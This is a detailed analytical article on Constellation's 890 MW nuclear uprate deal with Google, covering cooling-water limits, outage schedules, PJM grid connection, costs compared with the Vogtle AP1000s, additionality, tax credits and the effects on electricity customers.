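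### Cooling water and the Delaware River

States, not the NRC, limit the warm water that a plant releases into a river. Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey issue discharge permits under the federal Clean Water Act and normally renew them every five years. If an uprate would push a plant past its permitted temperature or flow, the owner must get new limits or reduce power when the water is too warm.

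The new turbines at Byron and Braidwood should not cause this problem, because they slightly reduce waste heat. Quad Cities draws water from the Mississippi, passes it through its condensers once and returns it warmer, so any additional waste heat would go into the river. LaSalle sends its waste heat to an artificial lake. The plant's NRC license also limits the temperature of the water available to its safety systems, and an extended uprate would make that limit harder to meet in hot weather.

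Limerick and Salem have another regulator, the Delaware River Basin Commission. Delaware, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and the federal government created it in 1961 to manage the river and its tributaries together. Projects that substantially affect the basin's water need its approval. Its main concerns are the water consumed at Limerick and the heat discharged into the river at Salem.

Limerick's cooling towers evaporate water that the plant draws from the Schuylkill River and other sources. When the Schuylkill is low, the plant has to rely more on those other sources, which include water pumped from the Delaware. An uprate of 1,014 MWt that produced 335 MW of electricity would add 679 MW of waste heat. If evaporation removed 80% of it, with each kilogram of water carrying away 2,400 kilojoules, the extra water loss would be

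679,000 kW × 0.80 ÷ 2,400 kJ/kg ≈ 226 kg/s,

or about 5 million gallons a day. That is roughly 14% more than the plant evaporates now. Constellation will need a revised approval from the commission if the total exceeds its present allowance, and the hardest days to supply the water will be the hot, dry ones when PJM most needs electricity.

Salem takes in much more water but returns nearly all of it. The plant can pump about 3 billion gallons a day from the Delaware estuary through its condensers. At that flow, its current waste heat warms the water by about 8.4°C. If the plant raised its thermal power by 7% and its electrical output by 226 MW, the water would warm by about 8.9°C.

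Even an extra half a degree at the outlet could matter, because the commission's limits for the estuary are narrow. Outside a designated area around the discharge, a plant may warm the water by no more than about 0.8°C in summer and 2.2°C the rest of the year. PSEG will have to show that the warmer plume stays within these limits or ask for a larger area. New Jersey also regulates the intake, which kills fish and larvae. The uprate need not draw in more of them if PSEG keeps the flow the same and accepts warmer discharge. Pumping more water would keep the discharge cooler but harm more fish.

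## Grid connection and the schedule to 2032

The companies have given only two dates for the uprates. They expect to deliver the first by 2028, World Nuclear News reports, and Corio promises all 890 MW before the end of 2032. When they announced the deal, neither company said in what order the plants or reactors would be uprated.

With its third-quarter results in November, Constellation promoted contracts that add capacity by pairing its existing plants with batteries, other new generation and demand response, according to Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*. These contracts don't change the dates in the Google deal, but they may bring in new supply while the reactor work goes on, because a developer can usually build a battery faster than an owner can complete an extended uprate.

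Google's figures suggest that roughly 540 MW of the Constellation uprates should be ready by the end of the decade, leaving about 350 MW for the last two years. Corio expects Google's nuclear agreements to deliver nearly 25% of the government's 5,000 MW goal by the end of the decade, or just under 1,250 MW. Restarting Duane Arnold would provide about 615 MW of that, and uprates at two Georgia Power plants about 96 MW. If both are finished by then, Constellation has to supply the rest.

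### Why the power arrives in steps

Crews can open a turbine or replace a steam dryer only while the reactor is shut down. A typical plant can run for up to two years without refueling (Constellation, 2025), so chances to do this work are far apart. Owners schedule most refueling outages for spring and fall, when demand for electricity is low.

Two reactors at one plant normally shut down for refueling at different times, so the plant keeps producing power and the same crews can work on one reactor and then the other. Limerick refuels one reactor each spring, Unit 1 in even years and Unit 2 in odd years, so identical uprates there would finish a year apart. Constellation plans to finish the turbine work at Byron's two units in fall 2027 and spring 2028. If it counts that work toward the Google deal, Byron will probably be the first plant to finish.

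Missing an outage is expensive. Suppose a Limerick reactor is due to gain 170 MW, but a part arrives a month late and the work has to wait for the next refueling. At a 90% capacity factor, the lost output is

170 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 × 2 years ≈ 2.7 million megawatt-hours.

Constellation could shut the reactor down just to install the part. A 30-day shutdown of a 1,160 MW reactor loses about 835,000 megawatt-hours, less than a third of what waiting would lose, so on energy alone the extra outage looks worthwhile. But a core loaded for two years at the old power would last only about 21 months at 14% higher power, so the owner would have to refuel early or let the power decline toward the end. An unplanned outage also needs hundreds of skilled workers at short notice. An owner might accept these drawbacks to avoid a long delay, but will usually wait out a short one.

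### A timeline for one extended uprate

The table shows illustrative dates for an extended uprate at Limerick 2, not Constellation's plan. The dates assume that the company applies for the Limerick uprate at the end of 2026 and that the NRC meets its targets.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Engineers analyze the plant at higher power, and Constellation orders the equipment that takes longest to make |
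| December 2026 | Constellation applies to the NRC |
| Spring 2027 | In the first outage, crews install equipment that works at either power level and attach instruments to the steam lines |
| February 2028 | The NRC reaches its target date for the safety evaluation |
| 2028 | Constellation settles the fuel design for the next core |
| Spring 2029 | In the second outage, crews install the remaining equipment and load the new fuel |
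| Summer 2029 | Operators raise the power in stages |

Splitting the installation between two outages keeps each one shorter. New pumps or a larger transformer can go in early because they work well at the old power. A high-pressure turbine is better installed in the second outage because it is sized for the larger steam flow. At the old power, its valves would stay partly closed and waste some of the steam's pressure.

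The fuel also has to be ready for the second outage. Fuel designers need to know the new power level many months ahead, so an approval that arrives a week before shutdown may be too late to use. Even if the NRC decides in February 2028, Limerick 1 probably can't finish its uprate that spring and would have to wait until its next chance in spring 2030.

A slower review would not necessarily delay Limerick 2. If the NRC took 23 months, as it did for Peach Bottom, approval would come in November 2028, before the spring 2029 outage. Constellation would have to order the fuel before the NRC decided, but it could start the new cycle at the old power if necessary. If the review took 29 months, the reactor would lose time at the higher power.

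After the second outage, operators first return the reactor to its old limit. Raising power from 3,515 to 4,016 MWt in five equal steps would add about 100 MWt, or 34 MW of electricity, each time, with a vibration check at each step. Vermont Yankee began this process in March 2006, paused when a vibration signal from its steam lines reached a preset limit, and got to full uprated power in May. A similar pause at Limerick would have little effect on the 2032 deadline, but a crack in a steam dryer could put the deadline at serious risk.

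### How much time each plant has to spare

The same reasoning gives a rough schedule for all six plants. The last column shows how many refueling outages remain before the end of 2032 if a reactor misses its first chance to finish the uprate.

| Plant | Likely work | Earliest completion at the two reactors | Later outages available, by reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron | New turbines | Fall 2027 and spring 2028 | 3 and 3 |
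| Braidwood | New turbines | Fall 2028 and spring 2029 | 2 and 2 |
| Quad Cities | Measurement uncertainty uprate | Spring 2028 and spring 2029 | 2 and 1 |
| Salem | Stretch uprate | 2028 or 2029 | About 2 each |
| Limerick | Extended uprate | Spring 2029 and spring 2030 | 1 and 1 |
| LaSalle | Extended uprate | Early 2030 and early 2031 | 1 and 0 |

The row for LaSalle is the least certain. The NRC list shows that Constellation plans to submit two extended uprates in the fourth quarter of 2027, and the row assumes these are for LaSalle's two reactors. They could just as well be for Calvert Cliffs, where the 190 MW promised to Amazon would be a gain of more than 10%. LaSalle's uprates would then have to be the only later extended uprates on Constellation's part of the list, which are single entries at the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Approval for the last of these would come in early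 2032 at the earliest, just when LaSalle 1 is due to refuel.

LaSalle 2's schedule has no slack, even with an application in 2027. The unit refuels in odd-numbered years, so if it misses the early 2031 outage, it cannot finish the uprate until 2033 without a special shutdown. That would delay about 146 MW, which is half of the plant's possible 292 MW gain and 16% of the whole deal.

Salem has more time, but its two owners must agree. Howland reports that PSEG describes the 200 MW uprate as a joint project with Constellation at Salem, which confirms the location of that capacity. One Salem reactor faces an extended outage that could also shift its later refueling dates, by up to several months if the repairs are difficult.

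### How PJM connects the added power

PJM's rules cover the electricity a plant delivers, not the heat its reactors produce. New turbines at Byron need no license amendment if they pass the NRC's tests, but Constellation still needs PJM's permission to send more power into the grid than the plant's connection agreement allows. An increase in thermal power requires both a license amendment and PJM's permission.

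The owner asks for a higher maximum output, which lets the plant sell more energy, and for more capacity interconnection rights, which let it sell that output in PJM's capacity market. PJM uses this market to pay plants to be available when the grid is short of power, in addition to what they earn from generating electricity. Without the rights, an uprate can still produce energy, but PJM can't count the added output toward the supply it needs for the hottest and coldest days.

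These rights are worth a lot at recent prices. For the year starting in June 2027, PJM's capacity price reached its cap of about $333 per megawatt-day. PJM credits a nuclear plant with roughly 95% of its capacity, to allow for breakdowns, so the full 890 MW would earn

890 MW × 0.95 × $333 × 365 days ≈ $103 million a year.

Constellation's contract with Google determines which company benefits from that money. PJM bases the rights mainly on summer output, so the capacity Constellation can sell may be somewhat below the advertised figure.

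To decide on a request, PJM's engineers add the extra power to a computer model of the future grid. They then remove one line or transformer at a time and check that the others can carry the load. Suppose a 2,320 MW plant has three lines that can each carry 1,300 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 1,160 MW each, which is within their limit. After a 343 MW uprate, they would have to carry 1,332 MW each, which is slightly over it. In a real grid, the lines don't share power equally and other plants use them too, but a small uprate can overload a line in the same way.

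The engineers also test stability. After a short circuit on a nearby line, a generator briefly speeds up because it can't deliver its power, and it has to get back in step with the grid when the fault clears. At higher output it speeds up more. Faster circuit breakers or a better voltage control system may solve the problem without a new line. If PJM finds that an uprate requires grid work, the owner generally pays for it, and the local transmission company has to finish it before the plant can use its full new rights.

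PJM studies connection requests in batches, and each batch goes through three phases. After each phase, owners decide whether to put down more money or withdraw. PJM then repeats its calculations, because each withdrawal changes the flows on the grid. An uprate normally goes through the same process as a new plant.

Constellation's claim, quoted by World Nuclear News, that uprates avoid the "interconnection bottlenecks" of new construction is therefore only partly right. An uprate still needs an interconnection study, but it avoids the search for a site, a new substation and usually a new line, which can take years and attract opposition from landowners. The plants also already have heavy transmission lines, which utilities built for them decades ago. The advantage will be smaller if nearby projects compete for the same spare grid capacity. All four Illinois plants connect to ComEd's network,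 where their uprates would add 450 MW to whatever else developers want to build.

In 2025 PJM's Reliability Resource Initiative gave a single group of projects a faster route to grid connection by adding them to a batch already under way. PJM chose the projects based on how much capacity they could provide and how soon. In May it selected 51 projects, totaling about 11,800 MW, from 94 applications. Gas plants accounted for most of the capacity, but the group also included nuclear uprates.

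Neither Corio nor World Nuclear News links any of the 11 reactors in the Google deal to this initiative. Limerick is a plausible candidate because Constellation announced its 340 MW project about two months after PJM made its choice, but the timing doesn't prove a link. An uprate outside the initiative could have an older connection request or be in the first regular batch under PJM's new rules, which closed to applications in spring 2026. An uprate that missed both would have to wait for a later batch. LaSalle's schedule is tight, so which of these routes applies could determine whether a finished uprate there can sell all its capacity on time.

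### What happened the last time

Peach Bottom is the best precedent for Limerick. The NRC approved its extended uprate in August 2014. Unit 2 could begin raising its power after its refueling outage that fall, and Unit 3 followed after its outage in fall 2015, a little over three years after Exelon applied for the uprate. At the same pace, Limerick's second reactor would be ready in early 2030, which agrees with the schedule above.

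Exelon needed two more approvals to get everything it wanted from Peach Bottom. One allowed the reactors to operate over a wider range of power and water flow, which makes the fuel easier to manage. The other was for a measurement uncertainty uprate. Sarikaya (2025), in *Analytical and Review Efficiencies for Power Uprate Submittals*, compares the plant with Nine Mile Point 2, a New York reactor that went through a similar sequence.

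| Approval | Nine Mile Point 2 | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Extended uprate | 31 months | 23 months |
| Wider operating range | 22 months | 18 months |
| Measurement uncertainty uprate | None listed | 9 months |
| Total review time | 53 months | 50 months |
| "Implementation time" | 76 months | 62 months |

The last row matches the time from the first application to the last approval. At Peach Bottom that was 62 months, from September 2012 to November 2017, and for about 12 of them the NRC was reviewing none of the applications. Sarikaya, an engineer at Constellation, presented the figures in support of combining such applications, which NEI also favors. If a combined review had taken as long as the longest single one, Peach Bottom would have had all its approvals after 23 months. But most of the gain in power came with the first approval, so the reactors didn't have to wait for the last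 one to produce more.

An extended or stretch uprate typically takes five to seven years, from the first planning before an application to operation at higher power, according to *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy for Idaho National Laboratory. A measurement uncertainty uprate takes two or three. At that pace, an extended or stretch uprate begun on the day of the Google announcement would finish between October 2031 and October 2033, which may be too late. Limerick has a better chance because Constellation announced its uprate in July 2025, so seven years would end in July 2032.

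In June 2009 Exelon announced a program of similar scale, with uprates across its nuclear fleet that would add 1,300 to 1,500 MW within eight years, about as much as a large new reactor. The program included Peach Bottom, where the outage that readied the second reactor came just over six years after the announcement. It also included extended uprates at Limerick and LaSalle, which Exelon deferred after cheap shale gas had lowered wholesale electricity prices, then canceled in June 2013. Exelon took a charge of roughly $100 million, and the program ended far short of its goal.

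Those two plants may account for as much as 635 MW of the Google deal, or 71%. Exelon stopped the earlier projects because it no longer expected to earn back the money, not because either plant had failed an engineering test or the NRC had refused an application. A 20-year contract makes a cancellation for that reason much less likely this time.

The contract can't remove the risk of rising costs, though. If equipment or labor becomes much more expensive, the agreed payments may no longer cover the investment, and Constellation would again have to decide whether to continue. The most vulnerable projects are those on which it has spent little so far. Constellation has presumably made most of the turbine purchases for Byron, while its work on LaSalle may still be mostly engineering studies.

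### Turbines, transformers and crews

Fidlow calls the supply chain "a critical path" in any uprate, so a late delivery can delay the whole project. His study, which drew on interviews with suppliers, lists steam dryers, main turbines, generators, transformers, moisture separator reheaters and feedwater heaters as the equipment with long delivery times. Limerick could need most of these. Boiling water reactors generally require a new steam dryer for an extended uprate, and the dryer trouble at Quad Cities is a good reason not to economize on that part.

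American factories have had little recent practice making parts for uprates. The NRC has approved 172 uprates, but no stretch or extended uprate since 2017. Suppliers lost orders, and some skilled workers retired or moved to other industries. Fidlow also blames poor demand forecasts and a lack of standard designs, because nearly every plant needs parts made to its own dimensions. A manufacturer that expects one order every few years has no reason to build a new production line.

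The NRC expects applications for 20 extended uprates by 2032, and several owners will want dryers, turbines and pumps for the same few outage seasons. Constellation has an advantage as the largest buyer. It can order matching equipment for both reactors at a plant, and Limerick's reactors are similar enough to Peach Bottom's that it may be able to reuse some of the earlier design work.

Transformers are harder to get because the nuclear industry competes for large ones with other buyers, including new gas plants, solar farms and data centers. A plant's main transformer raises the generator's voltage to that of the transmission lines. Large transformers commonly took two to four years to deliver in 2025. Their cores need a special magnetic steel that only one company makes in the United States. If a transformer takes three years, Constellation had to order one for Limerick 2 by spring 2026,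 months before Google signed, to have it in spring 2029. Some plants can avoid the wait by adding fans and oil pumps to their existing transformer, if its windings can carry the extra current.

Constellation expects the uprates to create about 7,200 construction jobs over the whole building period. About 4,200 will be in Illinois, according to a statement by State Senator Rezin that Miller quotes. That leaves about 3,000 for Limerick and Salem. Illinois gets more jobs for almost the same number of megawatts, probably because the work there is spread over four plants and more outages.

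Many of these workers travel from plant to plant and are busiest in spring and fall. In spring 2029, for example, Constellation may be finishing Limerick 2 and one of the Braidwood reactors while other owners refuel their own. The same welders and turbine specialists can't work at both plants at once, so Constellation may have to move an outage by a few weeks, pay more or train new people well in advance. At Limerick, Constellation is also installing new digital controls in phases during refueling outages, so technicians have to test two sets of changes before each restart.

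### What Google's AI tools could speed up

Constellation plans to use Google's AI software in its uprate work through what Corio calls "agentic workflows". In these, the software carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, comparing documents and drafting a report, while people set the goal and check the result. Neither company has estimated how many days or months this will save, and the work is too new to have produced a completed uprate.

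An uprate involves plenty of work that suits AI. Engineers have to find every calculation, procedure and alarm setting that assumes the old power limit, in records that go back to the 1970s. They then prepare an application that can run to thousands of pages. AI can search and cross-check such records much faster than people. It can also look for conflicts in an outage schedule, where thousands of jobs need the same cranes, rooms and crews. AI has less scope to change how the accident analyses are done, because the owner must use methods the NRC accepts and qualified engineers have to verify the results.

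Earlier projects show that the nuclear industry can use AI for these tasks, but they are not evidence that AI has shortened an uprate. The Diablo Canyon plant in California introduced an AI tool for searching its technical documents in 2024. In 2025, Westinghouse and Google demonstrated software that generates and improves work plans for building a new reactor. PJM also began working with Google and Tapestry, a grid project owned by Google's parent company, to process connection requests faster.

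A small saving in planning time could have a large effect or none. If AI let Constellation apply for LaSalle in June 2027 rather than December, approval would come in August 2028, assuming six weeks for acceptance and a 12-month review. That would be early enough for Unit 2's outage at the start of 2029. If the fuel and equipment were ready, that reactor could finish two years sooner, and the plant's tightest deadline would no longer be a problem. Saving six months at Limerick 2 would not speed up the work, because the reactor would still have to wait for spring 2029. Faster planning also would not help anywhere a transformer or turbine arrives last.

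Shorter outages would bring a smaller gain. Each day saved at a Byron reactor would add about 28,000 megawatt-hours, as much as its 40 MW uprate would produce in a month. Byron and Braidwood have nearly identical reactors, so comparing their outages would also be a fair test of Google's claim. Crews installed the first turbines at Byron 1 in a 31-day outage, months before the alliance with Google expanded. If the same job at Braidwood takes much less time, AI may be part of the reason, though the crews will also have done it before.

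## How 890 MW compares with a new reactor, and how much of it is new

Corio calls the uprates "roughly the equivalent" of a new large reactor. The natural comparison is the Westinghouse AP1000, which produces about 1,100 MW and is the only large reactor that American companies have both started and finished building this century. The 890 MW from the uprates is 81% of one AP1000, or about as much as three 300 MW small modular reactors.

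### Capacity and yearly energy

An uprate produces power whenever its reactor runs, so it has the same capacity factor as the rest of the plant. Constellation's nuclear fleet had a capacity factor of 93% in the second quarter of 2026, ANS reports. At that rate the uprates would produce

890 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.93 ≈ 7.25 million megawatt-hours a year.

| | Capacity | Yearly energy at 93% |
|---|---|---|
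| Google uprates | 890 MW | 7.25 million MWh |
| One AP1000 | 1,100 MW | 8.96 million MWh |
| One small modular reactor | 300 MW | 2.44 million MWh |

The real figure may be slightly higher, because that quarter had unusually many refueling days. A year earlier, with half as many, the fleet reached 94.8%.

If the 97 MW at Salem is only Constellation's share, the uprates will add about 1,020 MW, or 93% of an AP1000. "Roughly the equivalent" is fair in either case. Spreading the capacity over 11 reactors also helps the grid. When an AP1000 shuts down unexpectedly, PJM has to replace 1,100 MW at once. A shutdown at one of the uprated reactors removes at most about 170 MW of the new capacity, along with the reactor's existing output.

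### Cost per kilowatt

Constellation's investment works out at

$4.3 billion ÷ 890,000 kW ≈ $4,830 per kilowatt

for the whole deal, and

$2.0 billion ÷ 450,000 kW ≈ $4,440 per kilowatt

for Illinois alone.

The only AP1000s in the United States are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Georgia Power and its partners expected them to cost about $14 billion. The final cost was about $35 billion, including interest and the money that Westinghouse's parent company paid to leave the project after Westinghouse went bankrupt. The two reactors deliver about 2,230 MW, so the cost was

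$35 billion ÷ 2,230,000 kW ≈ $15,700 per kilowatt,

more than three times that of the uprates. Companies usually quote the cost of an uprate without interest during construction, though, and without interest Vogtle cost roughly $11,000 per kilowatt. That is still 2.3 times as much. To match the uprates, the next AP1000 would have to cost about $5.3 billion.

A new reactor also lasts longer, which a price per kilowatt doesn't reflect. The table below assumes that the uprates run for 30 years and the new reactors for 60, and that the owners repay the cost in equal yearly installments at 5% interest.

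| | Google uprates | Vogtle 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost per kilowatt | $4,830 | $15,700 |
| Assumed life | 30 years | 60 years |
| Yearly repayment per kilowatt | $314 | $829 |
| Repayment per megawatt-hour | $39 | $102 |

The extra 30 years lower Vogtle's yearly repayment by only 19%, because at 5% interest, money earned that far in the future is worth little today. The figures leave out fuel and staff. Including staff would widen the gap, since a new plant has to hire operators, guards and maintenance crews, while an uprated plant already has them.

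The uprate at Calvert Cliffs, which the Amazon agreement covers, looks much more expensive than the Google ones. Constellation attributes more than $7 billion of investment and about 1,080 MW to the two agreements together, according to World Nuclear News. Subtracting the Google deal leaves about $2.7 billion for the 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs, or $14,200 per kilowatt, nearly as much as Vogtle. The money probably also pays for other work there, since Constellation describes the Amazon agreement as supporting "continued investment in and expansion of" the plant. The Google total may include some such work too, in which case the added megawatts cost less than $4,830 per kilowatt.

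### Time, and what only a new reactor brings

Vogtle's owners applied for their license in March 2008 and poured the first concrete for Unit 3 in March 2013. Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, each about seven years late. Constellation plans to finish the last of the Google uprates about six years after announcing the deal.

The Department of Energy has offered conditional loans toward ten AP1000s and expects bulk orders of equipment to shorten deployment by up to three years. If a company had started pouring concrete for a reactor on the day Google signed, the reactor would start in early 2037 at the pace of Vogtle 3. Saving the full three years would move that to early 2034, still more than a year after the last uprate. The finished uprates would produce about 29 million megawatt-hours from 2033 through 2036, more than an AP1000 produces in three years.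 Corio's claim that uprates are "years quicker" therefore holds, even with some delay at Limerick or LaSalle.

An uprate, however, lasts only until the existing plant closes. Even if the NRC renews every license a second time, the added capacity at Quad Cities would last only until 2052, about 24 years. At Limerick 2, it could last until 2069. A new AP1000 starts with a 40-year license, which its owner can apply to renew.

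Building a reactor also makes the next one easier. Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3 because crews had already done the work once, and a site with one new reactor often has room for another. Uprates are finite, and the remaining national potential of 6,000 to 8,000 MW is less than the 11,000 MW that the ten AP1000s would supply. Completing every remaining uprate would provide only 2% to 3% of the increase President Trump seeks in American nuclear capacity, from 100 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. For this reason, Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the country still needs to build and restart reactors.

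### Would the uprates have happened anyway?

Capacity is "additional" to a contract if it would not exist without the contract. All 890 MW will be new to the grid, but Constellation might have added some of it without Google's contract.

The companies argue that uprates cost more than the market reliably pays, that Google's 20-year commitment makes up for this, and that the capacity is therefore being added because of Google's contract. Corio writes that Google has now "enabled" more than 1.5 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity through uprates and restarts.

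The main difficulty for this argument is that Constellation began work on uprates before it had a contract with Google. When it announced the new turbines for Braidwood and Byron in 2023, Joe Dominguez called the projects "a direct result of state and federal policies". The company wrote that federal support had led it to reconsider uprates it had canceled a decade earlier. Crews installed the first turbines at Byron months before Google signed.

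Neither company has stated whether the 450 MW for Illinois includes this turbine work, which Constellation now expects will add 158 MW. It probably does. If so, the known uprates at the eight plants that the federal loan would cover total 1,043 MW, close to the US Department of Energy's figure of nearly 1,100 MW. Counting the turbine work separately would raise the total to 1,201 MW, which is too high unless the department left out work already under way.

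The costs are also consistent with the Illinois total including the turbine work. Subtracting that work's $800 million and 158 MW leaves $1.2 billion for 292 MW, or about $4,110 per kilowatt, a plausible price for an extended uprate at LaSalle. If the turbine work were separate, the four plants would gain 608 MW, and Braidwood and Byron would probably need higher thermal power as well as new turbines. Constellation has announced no such plan.

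The rest of the capacity also resembles an older plan. Bloomberg's *Top US Nuke Plant Owner Wants to Add Equivalent of One Reactor* (2024) reports that Dominguez expected uprates to add about 1,000 MW across the company's 14 nuclear plants. That was more than two years before the Google deal. Constellation's contracts with Google, Amazon, Meta and Walmart now support

890 + 190 + 30 + 30 = 1,140 MW,

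only a little more than Dominguez had described.

How much of the 890 MW is additional depends on how firm a plan must be to count as something Constellation would have done anyway.

| What is left out | Capacity that could be additional |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 890 MW |
| The turbine work announced in 2023 | 732 MW |
| The turbine work, and Limerick's uprate announced in 2025 | 389 MW |
| Everything that fits within the 1,000 MW plan of 2024 | Little or none |

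Counting none of the 2024 plan as new capacity is too strict, because the plan might not have been carried out. Exelon canceled much of a similar-sized 2009 plan when prices fell. Dominguez also told analysts that uprates could add "up to" 1,000 MW, so he was describing an ambition rather than firm decisions.

Crediting the contract with all 890 MW is too generous, because work that began before the contract cannot depend on it. If the turbine work is in the deal, Google can have caused at most 732 MW. If the remaining projects had an even chance of going ahead without Google, the contract adds 366 MW on average. It adds 549 MW if that chance was one in four, and 183 MW if it was three in four. Nobody outside Constellation knows the right probability, and it surely differs between plants. Google's contract probably matters most at LaSalle, where Constellation had announced the least beforehand.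 Walton writes that the Google and Amazon contracts are "supporting" almost 1.1 gigawatts of expansions, which is easier to defend than Google's "enabled".

### Tax credits and the federal loan

The 45Y federal tax credit, which Constellation cited in 2023, applies to new carbon-free electricity, including the added output of an uprated reactor. It is worth about $30 per megawatt-hour for ten years if the owner meets rules on wages and apprenticeships. In 2025 Congress ended it early for wind and solar but kept the full credit for nuclear projects that begin construction by the end of 2033.

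If all the added output qualifies, the credit is worth

7.25 million MWh × $30 ≈ $218 million a year,

or about $2.2 billion over ten years. Discounted at 5%, that is worth about $1.7 billion at the start, or 39% of the $4.3 billion investment. Corio does not mention the credit in explaining why the uprates are going ahead.

With the tax credit, the uprates could be profitable even without a buyer like Google. Suppose Constellation sold the added output in the market at $45 per megawatt-hour, close to recent wholesale prices in PJM. Capacity payments at the 2027 price would add about $14 and the tax credit $30, for a total of $89. That is more than the cost of repaying the investment over 20 years, which is roughly $49 to $62 depending on the interest rate, plus a few dollars for fuel and upkeep.

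That result holds only while prices stay high. The credit ends after ten years, PJM sets capacity prices one year at a time, and wholesale prices in northern Illinois are often below the PJM average. If the wholesale price were $25 per megawatt-hour, with capacity payments back at $3 and no credit, revenue would fall to $28. The companies' case is therefore much stronger when it rests on the risk of low prices than on today's prices. Google's contract protects Constellation from a repeat of the price slump that ended the earlier program.

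The government is also offering to take on some of the risk. If Salem, which is not on the loan list, accounts for about $0.5 billion of the cost of the Google uprates, the federal loan could cover up to 80% of the other $3.8 billion, or about $3.1 billion. Constellation would save about $31 million in the first year for each percentage point that the federal rate is below a commercial one.

Constellation signed with Google before it received the loan offer, but it could already expect federal money. The Department of Energy had launched its uprate program, UPRISE, in March 2026, partly to bring plant owners and large customers together. World Nuclear News quotes Dominguez saying that the loan "can help us move faster and go further", which implies that the contracts with Google and Amazon had not fully settled the pace and extent of the work.

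Google and the department now both count these uprates toward the government's goal of 5 gigawatts. Both may have helped, but they can't each be the sole reason for the same megawatt. Taxpayers are partly responsible for the added capacity if the projects needed the tax credit and the loan as well as the contract. If the contract alone was enough, the loan mainly raises Constellation's profit or lowers Google's price.

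### The case for jobs and the environmental objection

Pat Devaney of the Illinois AFL-CIO, which represents almost 900,000 workers, called the deal "responsible growth", according to a Chicago Tribune article that Miller quotes. State Senator Rezin, whose district includes the areas around Braidwood and LaSalle, also welcomed it. Their best argument is that the work goes to places that already depend on nuclear plants. Braidwood and Byron were close to early retirement until Illinois passed a law in 2021 to support them, and an owner that has just bought new turbines for a plant has a good reason to keep it open.

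The uprates will add less lasting employment than the job totals suggest. The 7,200 construction jobs are temporary, and many will last only as long as an outage. The 4,400 existing jobs are at plants Constellation has not announced plans to close. An uprate adds few permanent positions, whereas Vogtle 3 and 4 created about 800, so for the unions an uprate is a good project but does not replace a new reactor.

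Jennifer Walling, who runs the Illinois Environmental Council, objects that Google is supporting nuclear power and natural gas instead of wind and solar. In 2025 Google agreed to buy most of the output of a gas plant in Decatur, Illinois, though the developer plans to capture most of the plant's carbon dioxide. The council generally opposes nuclear power, but Walling said it had backed packages that included both nuclear and renewables when the renewable investment was larger.

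The objection is stronger on cost than supporters of the deal usually admit. If onshore wind costs $1,700 per kilowatt, $4.3 billion would buy about 2,530 MW. At a capacity factor of 35%, those wind farms would produce 7.8 million megawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the uprates. PJM credits onshore wind with roughly 40% of its capacity when it plans for the hours of greatest need, so the wind farms would count for about 1,010 MW, compared with 846 MW for the uprates.

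But a developer would have to find sites for about 500 large turbines, win local approval and wait for grid connections, while Constellation already has the land and the lines. Reactors also keep running through a week of calm weather, and each additional wind farm helps less in such a week because the others are idle too. Wind projects starting now generally can't get the federal credit that uprates can. Google could buy both, which would be better for the climate than either alone. Walling's objection is strongest if spending on uprates means fewer contracts for wind and solar, but whether it does is unclear from the announcement.

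### What other customers pay

Corio's promise that other customers will bear none of the costs is plausible for the construction work. But Knapp reports that Google presents the arrangement as a way to meet its growing needs without shifting the cost of that growth to residential customers. That claim is much broader, because Google's data centers affect what everyone in PJM pays.

PJM's capacity auction pays nearly all plants in an area the same price, so a small increase in price applies to a very large amount of capacity. In the auction for the year starting in June 2027, PJM bought about 135,000 MW. Each additional $10 per megawatt-day therefore costs

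135,000 MW × $10 × 365 days ≈ $493 million a year.

That is more than Constellation would need each year to repay the whole $4.3 billion at 8% interest.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets for abuses, argues that data centers are raising other people's bills. It estimated that existing and expected data centers added about $23 billion to the cost of three capacity auctions held in 2024 and 2025, nearly half the total. Most of that money went to power plants that already existed. The monitor proposes that data centers bring their own new generation so that their demand does not raise prices for everyone else.

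Google can reply that it is doing this, at least in part, and that high prices encourage owners to invest. Another 846 MW of creditable capacity also lowers the price for all customers when an auction clears below its price cap. Corio expects "significant cost savings for the system" but gives no amount for PJM. For a smaller uprate agreement in Georgia, Corio puts the benefit to customers at about $900 million.

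The benefit is smaller when supply is very short. In the auction for 2027, the price reached its cap and PJM still fell about 6,600 MW short of its reliability target. An extra 846 MW would have cut the shortfall to about 5,800 MW but left the price at the cap. The grid would have been more reliable, but customers would have paid about $103 million more in total because PJM would have bought more capacity at the same price.

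Data centers that connect in 2027 will add to demand before the first uprate is due. They may also need new transmission lines, whose cost utilities often spread across many customers. Google's claim is accurate for the uprates themselves, but it would hold for the company's growth as a whole only if new supply arrived as fast as new demand and Google paid for the lines.

### Google's demand and the 2,700 MW from existing plants

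Google's data centers used about 31 million megawatt-hours worldwide in 2024, about 6.5 million (27%) more than the year before. When all 11 uprates are finished in 2032, they will produce only slightly more electricity each year than that increase.

Demand within PJM is growing quickly as well. Exelon's utilities consider about 11,000 MW of data center demand highly likely, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026). These utilities include ComEd in northern Illinois and PECO around Philadelphia, close to most of the plants in the deal. The uprates equal 8% of that demand, which comes from many companies besides Google.

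Google's other contract, for 2,700 MW from existing plants, adds nothing to supply unless it keeps open a plant that would otherwise close. Such a closure is unlikely soon, because capacity prices are at their cap, the government supports existing reactors through a separate tax credit until 2032, and Constellation is seeking to extend its reactors' licenses. A 15-year contract could still protect a plant if prices collapse in the 2030s.

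New capacity makes up 25% of Google's purchases from Constellation, compared with 17% of the Walmart agreement at Dresden (30 MW of about 176 MW). Constellation (2026) says Walmart will buy energy, capacity and environmental attributes (the right to claim the power as emissions-free). A company can validly make that claim in its accounts, but an existing reactor's emissions-free output was already on the grid.

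Dominguez defends contracts with existing plants as the faster option. ANS reports that he told analysts in August they would be the "bedrock" of the data economy's early phase, because the country can't wait for a new power plant before it connects each data center. That is hard to dispute as a description of how the industry will get power in the next few years. But it also supports the market monitor's main point that if data centers connect years before new plants open, other customers must compete with them for the same supply in the meantime.

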